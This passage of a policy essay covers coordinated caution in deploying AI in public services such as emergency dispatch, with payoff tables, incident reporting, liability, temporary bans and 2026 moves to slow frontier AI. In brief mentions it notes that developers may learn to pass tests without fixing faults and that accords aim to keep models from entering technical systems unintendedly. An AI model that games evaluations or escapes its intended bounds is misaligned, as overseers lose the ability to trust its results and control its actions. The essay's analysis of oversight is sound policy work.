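A threshold that is too strict can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose shadow mode shows that dispatchers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls as low-risk, or about three a year at one centre. The software's true rate is 1 in 5,000, or about 0.6 a year. If the centre keeps relying on dispatchers for ten years while it tries to prove that the software's rate is below 1 in 10,000, about 24 more callers will get the wrong label than if it had used the software from the start. The software would also almost certainly fail the test.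 Using it as an adviser in the meantime could prevent some of those errors.

The centre should therefore use the measured human rate as its starting threshold and set a stricter one only for stated reasons. Two good reasons are the risk that the same fault will affect all ten centres and the dispatchers' loss of practice. If neither applies, as in a one-centre trial with full staff on duty, a threshold close to the human rate is easier to defend.

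As with Waymo, the human average may still be the wrong comparison, especially if a dispatch centre could raise that average with more staff or better training. Britain's standard for self-driving cars avoids this problem by using a careful and competent driver as the benchmark. A dispatch centre could likewise compare the software with rested, experienced dispatchers on the same calls, a demanding standard that some people already meet.

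## How researchers, regulators and operators can hold back together

A supplier that spends another year testing its dispatch software may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each may deploy early even if all of them would rather everyone waited. Agencies can face similar pressure when a finance ministry compares their costs.

### Why waiting alone can be a losing choice

Suppose two suppliers sell dispatch software to the same region. Each can wait until tests have shown that its product is reliable, or deploy it now. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the suppliers:

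| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A deploys** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each deploy an AI system now or wait until it is more reliable. If only one deploys, it wins most of the contracts. If both deploy, they share the market but also suffer from the failures and lost trust that follow. If B waits, A's payoff is 4 for deploying and 3 for waiting. If B deploys, A's payoff is 2 for deploying and 1 for waiting. B faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by deploying whatever the other does, so both deploy and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

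A penalty of 2 for deploying unproven software changes the choice:

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| **A deploys** | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each supplier now does better by 1 if it waits, whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the regulator caught every unproven deployment. If it caught only one in four, a penalty of 2 would average 0.5 per unproven deployment, and the regulator would have to raise the penalty above 4.

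Suppliers that compete year after year may hold back even if no one penalizes early deployment. If A deploys early, it gains 1 that year, but B then stops waiting too, and A loses 1 in every later year. Waiting is in A's interest as long as it expects at least one more year of competition on average. This works only if B can see what A has done, but a supplier can easily describe a full deployment as a trial.

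The example applies more to suppliers than to public agencies. Two neighbouring emergency call centres don't compete for callers, and no rival agency was pushing the FAA when it extended SMART nationwide.

### Problems that a penalty can't solve

Sometimes an agency deploys early because it can't run the service any other way. Suppose budget cuts leave two agencies so short of staff that waiting is worth 3 less to each of them than in the first table. An agency that waits now gets 0 if the other waits and −2 if the other deploys. Even with the penalty, an agency that deploys gets 2 if the other waits and 0 if the other deploys, so both still deploy. A penalty above 4 would make them wait, but each would then get 0, which is less than the 2 each would get if both deployed without a penalty. These agencies need money for staff, or software that helps the staff they have.

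A separate problem is that operators may not know whether a system is reliable. Suppose a proper test of a dispatch program costs $300,000, and each of ten dispatch centres would gain $100,000 from knowing the result. No centre will pay for the test alone, although together they would gain $1 million. They could fund it by paying $30,000 each, which fining centres for using an untested program wouldn't achieve.

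Suppliers may also lack information about each other. If deploying alone brought a payoff of only 2.5 instead of 4, each supplier would prefer to wait as long as the other did, but might still deploy for fear that the other was about to. A promise that both can check would then be enough to keep them both waiting.

### Sharing reports of failures

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

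Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, partly because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in about two million reports, and NASA issues alerts about hazards they describe.

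Such reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them. Data also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found, from data the FAA already had, that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years.

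Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Those reports made the comparison between Waymo and human drivers possible, and they gave NHTSA grounds for its case against Cruise. But NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only if a company publishes its mileage, as Waymo does. The regulator also doesn't require reports of near misses or traffic violations, such as those involving Waymo's cars and school buses in Austin.

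Public services that use AI could combine the two systems. Suppose a fault in dispatch software endangers a caller once in a million calls. A centre with 1,000 calls a day will see it about once in 2.7 years and probably treat it as a freak event. A hundred such centres will see it about 36 times a year, so even if staff report only one case in ten, there will be three or four similar reports a year. The National Academies want such systems to cover near misses, have an independent body analyse the causes, and enforce upgrades of products already in use. A supplier that has already sold its software may otherwise have little reason to pay for repairs.

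### Buying on the same terms

Public agencies can also refuse together to buy software without evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a full test costs a supplier $2 million and each contract earns it $100,000. The supplier would turn away a single agency that demanded the test, but 30 agencies with the same demand would bring in $3 million, enough to cover it. No supplier could then win those contracts by skipping the test.

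Government purchasing has raised safety standards before. In 1964, Congress told the US government's purchasing agency to set safety requirements for the cars it bought. When the government issued its first safety standards for all new cars in 1967, it based many of them on those requirements.

Joint efforts to hold back unreliable AI are recent. San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, through which local governments share contract terms and a fact sheet that asks suppliers how they trained and tested a system. There is little public evidence yet on whether this has kept unreliable products out of use. The fact sheet is also weaker than an independent test, because the supplier fills it in.

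Common conditions should also cover later versions of the software, since a supplier may change it after winning the contract. They could give every buyer the right to learn about failures at other customers' sites and to return to an earlier version. The ten dispatch centres that pool their results would need such terms for their data to stay valid.

### Regulators acting together

When regulators in different countries agree on what they expect, a supplier can't avoid those expectations by moving to a more lenient country, and it can prepare one set of evidence for all the regulators. The nuclear regulators' principles and the cybersecurity agencies' guidance on operational technology are both attempts at this. Both are recent and voluntary, and neither comes with figures on how many operators follow it, so their effect is unknown.

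Aviation has much more experience with joint work, and some of it shows the risk of relying on another regulator's judgment. Europe's regulator had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, under an agreement that spares manufacturers duplicate reviews. This let the FAA's mistake spread to other countries, much as an error in a shared model reaches every office that uses it. After the second crash, however, regulators made their own decisions. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and the EU did so on 12 March, a day before the United States. The European regulator then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

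Regulators could share incident data and test methods but each decide separately whether a product is safe enough. This costs more than accepting one another's approvals, and the extra cost is easiest to justify where a failure could kill many people.

### Liability and insurance

Courts and legislators can make those who deploy a system pay for the harm it causes. The agency that saved $2 million a year by risking a $500 million failure would have to pay at least $5 million a year to insure against that failure in full, which is more than the software saves. Insurers may also ask for evidence before they set a price.

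Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. If a supplier has assets of $50 million, a 1% annual chance of a $500 million failure costs it at most $500,000 a year on average. Compulsory insurance solves this problem if insurers are willing to sell it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI. An exclusion can be a useful warning, but it makes victims less likely to be compensated.

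Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires insurers to pay people injured by a car that was driving itself. Insurers can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims don't have to prove what went wrong in the software. The law is largely untested so far because self-driving cars are only starting to arrive in Britain.

The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume under certain conditions that the product was defective. The rules cover death, injury and damage to property, so they would help a patient hurt by dispatch software but not a family wrongly refused a benefit.

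Liability works less well against public agencies. Governments are often immune from claims about policy choices, and when they do pay, as Australia did after Robodebt, the money comes from taxpayers rather than from the officials who made the decision. Publishing who approved a system and on what evidence may influence those officials more.

### Bans that end

A legislature or regulator can temporarily forbid one use of a technology without restricting others. In 2020, after a school district in Lockport had installed facial recognition, New York State suspended the use of biometric technology in schools and ordered a study. The study found in 2023 that the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh its benefits. The education commissioner then banned it in schools but let districts decide whether to use other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers.

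That ban stopped a race between districts, and the study gave the state grounds to end the ban for some tools and extend it for others. Without the study, officials would have known no more when the ban expired than when it began. But this took almost three years, which would be a long wait for a technology that could save lives.

The grounding of the 737 MAX was a temporary ban with technical conditions for ending it. US airlines could fly the aircraft again after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training. The lawmakers who asked the FAA to pause SMART could not impose such conditions by letter.

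A ban should specify both the use and how much of the decision is delegated to software. A state could stop software from refusing benefits on its own but let it advise caseworkers or approve simple claims. People would then keep some of the advantages of automation while researchers studied the riskier use.

### What researchers can supply

All these instruments depend on someone being able to tell proven software from unproven software. The National Academies list ten research gaps that hinder this, based on the state of the field at the end of 2024.

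Few public datasets exist for safety-critical uses, although shared datasets drove much of the earlier progress in machine learning. The National Academies want new datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm could result in each. A dataset for emergency dispatch might separate clear calls, calls on bad lines and calls from people who play down their symptoms. A program would pass only if its risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, stayed below a limit for every plausible mix of these calls. A program trained this way may become too cautious and treat almost every call as urgent, so the National Academies also suggest programs that switch between models as conditions change.

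Researchers have methods to show which features or training examples influenced a program's output. These could reveal, for example, that a dispatch program relies on a care home's phone number. The methods take a lot of human work, so they don't yet suit systems with many outputs.

Some methods can replace a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 99% probability. For the woman with nausea and an aching jaw, the set might be "stomach upset" and "heart attack", and the desk could send an ambulance because of the second. The guarantee depends on new calls resembling the ones used to set up the method. No general version exists for complicated predictions, such as the paths of every car and pedestrian at a junction. Engineers can at least correct a car's predictions quickly, because the true paths are known seconds later, whereas a benefit office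 may never learn whether a refusal was right.

The largest gap is between testing a model and testing the service that uses it. The National Academies divide good performance into reliability under expected conditions, robustness under somewhat different ones, and resilience, the ability to keep working or recover when something unforeseen happens. Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on reliability, begun work on robustness and mostly neglected resilience. A dispatch centre could already contribute to work on resilience by publishing the results of its fallback drills.

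**Outside tests.** Researchers who don't sell a system can check its suppliers' claims. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial into normal use. They want these minimums to rise with the agent's autonomy, because an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. They also want testers to repeat the tests over time and vary the tasks, so that developers can't prepare for a fixed set of questions. They warn that developers may still learn to score well without removing the underlying faults, and that organisations could use a good score to justify deploying an agent too soon.

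Outside testers can be more or less independent of the companies they assess. OpenAI and Google gave the Princeton team computing credits for its tests of their models. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, which is easier when anyone can download a model. A public body could fund such work and require companies to give testers access, so that testers don't depend on the companies' goodwill.

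Testers also have to keep up with AI's progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their work doesn't concern dispatch or welfare, but if tests of general models fall behind, services will have to rely more on their own tests.

If 20 hospitals test an alert system that makes no difference, about one will find a statistically significant effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If only that hospital publishes, other hospitals will think the system has an effect. Agencies could prevent this by registering each trial before it starts and publishing the result whatever it is. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model was valuable partly because it reported a disappointing result.

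**Monitoring dependence.** No single operator can see how many others rely on the same supplier. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, to make such dependence visible. The researchers are studying energy and water in detail and food and telecommunications more briefly, with interviews, surveys, scenario exercises and workshops for operators and regulators. They plan to produce a set of indicators that covers three things:

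- **Exposure**, such as how many of a water company's decisions involve AI.
- **Sources of fragility**, such as reliance on one supplier or the loss of staff who can run a pump by hand.
- **Safeguards**, such as whether the company has rehearsed working without the AI.

The separation is useful because two companies with equal exposure can face very different risks. If one has practised manual control and the other has not, only the second needs urgent attention. RAND Europe finds that information on where British infrastructure uses AI is limited. The project is still developing its indicators, so there is no evidence yet that they predict failures. The indicators will also depend on operators being frank about their weaknesses, which is more likely if their answers are confidential.

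### The 2026 moves to slow frontier AI

In 2026 several companies and governments discussed slowing the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They worried mainly about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the models, rather than errors in public services. The episode still shows how competitors behave when many of them say they would like to slow down.

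Employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter about "pacing the frontier". In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and coordinating with China while continuing export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step.

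The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. One of the controls is meant to stop models from entering technical systems in unintended ways, which would also matter to a power or water company.

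On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Until the auditors report, nobody outside the companies can judge whether the accord has changed anything.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. An assessor who sees only what the company selects may miss a problem that staff know about.

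At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors, and limits on the pace of frontier development. Under these principles, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the government could block unsafe models, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next. Congressman Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

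Neither approach is law. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, American legislation has largely stalled. This may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

If AI developers released new general models less often, public services would have more time to see how each version of a product performs, such as a dispatch program, because suppliers often build their products on these models. Dispatch centres would still need to run their own tests, since even a carefully audited general model could send an ambulance to the wrong address.

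### How voluntary promises have held up

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the unconditional version of that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it might not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The same reasoning applies in the first table, where a company that waits alone gets 1. The policy change is good evidence that even a company that wants to be cautious will hesitate to bind itself when its rivals are free to continue.

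Since then, however, Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also began an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model to research the next one's capabilities. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. A company can therefore slow down voluntarily for weeks even under strong competition, but Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself and could end it at any time.

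Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes. Before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic repeatedly told investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests.

Companies would find it easier to hold back if they could see whether others were doing so. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested that this could help track progress across the industry. For public services, an open register of which agencies use which systems, and how much they delegate to them, would serve the same purpose and be much easier to check.

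### Does joint caution protect incumbents?

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that Anthropic would gain from the rules its chief executive proposes because they would depend on evaluators close to the company. The article is partisan, and its claims about personal ties don't show whether the rules would work. But the general worry that such rules can favor established companies is reasonable. If a test costs $2 million, a supplier with 200 customers has to recover $10,000 from each, while a newcomer with 10 customers has to recover $200,000 from each.

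Governments can reduce this advantage by paying for shared tests that any supplier may enter and by letting newcomers run their software in shadow mode. Auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they assess. Public bodies should set the rules themselves, since an agreement between competing suppliers to delay their products could break competition law.

Early deployment protects incumbents too. An agency that has rebuilt its work around one supplier's software will find it hard to switch, even if a better product appears a year later. A delay with an open test could therefore help a newcomer more than it hurts.

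### Does it leave people with poor services waiting?

When operators hold back together, they delay a good system everywhere at once. Suppose 100 emergency call centres are considering a program that is probably sound but has not been tested in use. A sound program would prevent two deaths a year at each centre, and a faulty one would cause four. Five centres try it for a year while the other 95 wait, and the trial is certain to reveal any fault.

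Waiting leads to 190 extra deaths if the program is sound and prevents 380 if it is faulty. With a 60% chance that the program is sound, the expected numbers are 114 extra deaths and 152 prevented, so waiting is better. If the centres were more than two-thirds sure that the program was sound, they would save more lives on average by all deploying it at once and withdrawing it if the fault appeared.

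People who would die while waiting for a sound program have a strong claim against delay, and no rule removes it. Centres can reduce the harm by holding the trial where the present service is worst, provided that there are enough staff there to take over. The penalty in the two-supplier example should apply only to unproven deployment, so that it doesn't discourage such trials. The centres also need a deadline for deciding once the trial ends. Without one, a joint delay can continue simply because nobody wants to go first.

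### Does it leave less careful countries ahead?

In May 2026, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier AI, saying he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). Under the draft, a voluntary scheme would have given the government 90 days to review new models. The order he later signed gave it 30 days, according to PPC Land. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

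The objection to one country slowing down alone is strongest for frontier models, which have military uses and can help build better models. That country could lose an advantage it might not regain. The usual reply is to combine a slower pace at home with export controls and international agreements. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this does not commit either country to slowing down.

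Competitive pressure is much weaker for public services. If a Polish emergency centre waits a year to let software dispatch ambulances, it doesn't lose callers to a centre in another country. It may also learn from the other country's experience if the failures there become public.

Suppliers in a less careful country may gain experience sooner and sell better products later. But they will also need buyers who trust them. China's C919 airliner has carried passengers at home since 2023, but airlines in the EU can't fly it until the European regulator approves it. If enough countries set similar conditions for AI in public services, a supplier that skipped the tests at home would still have to pass them to sell abroad.
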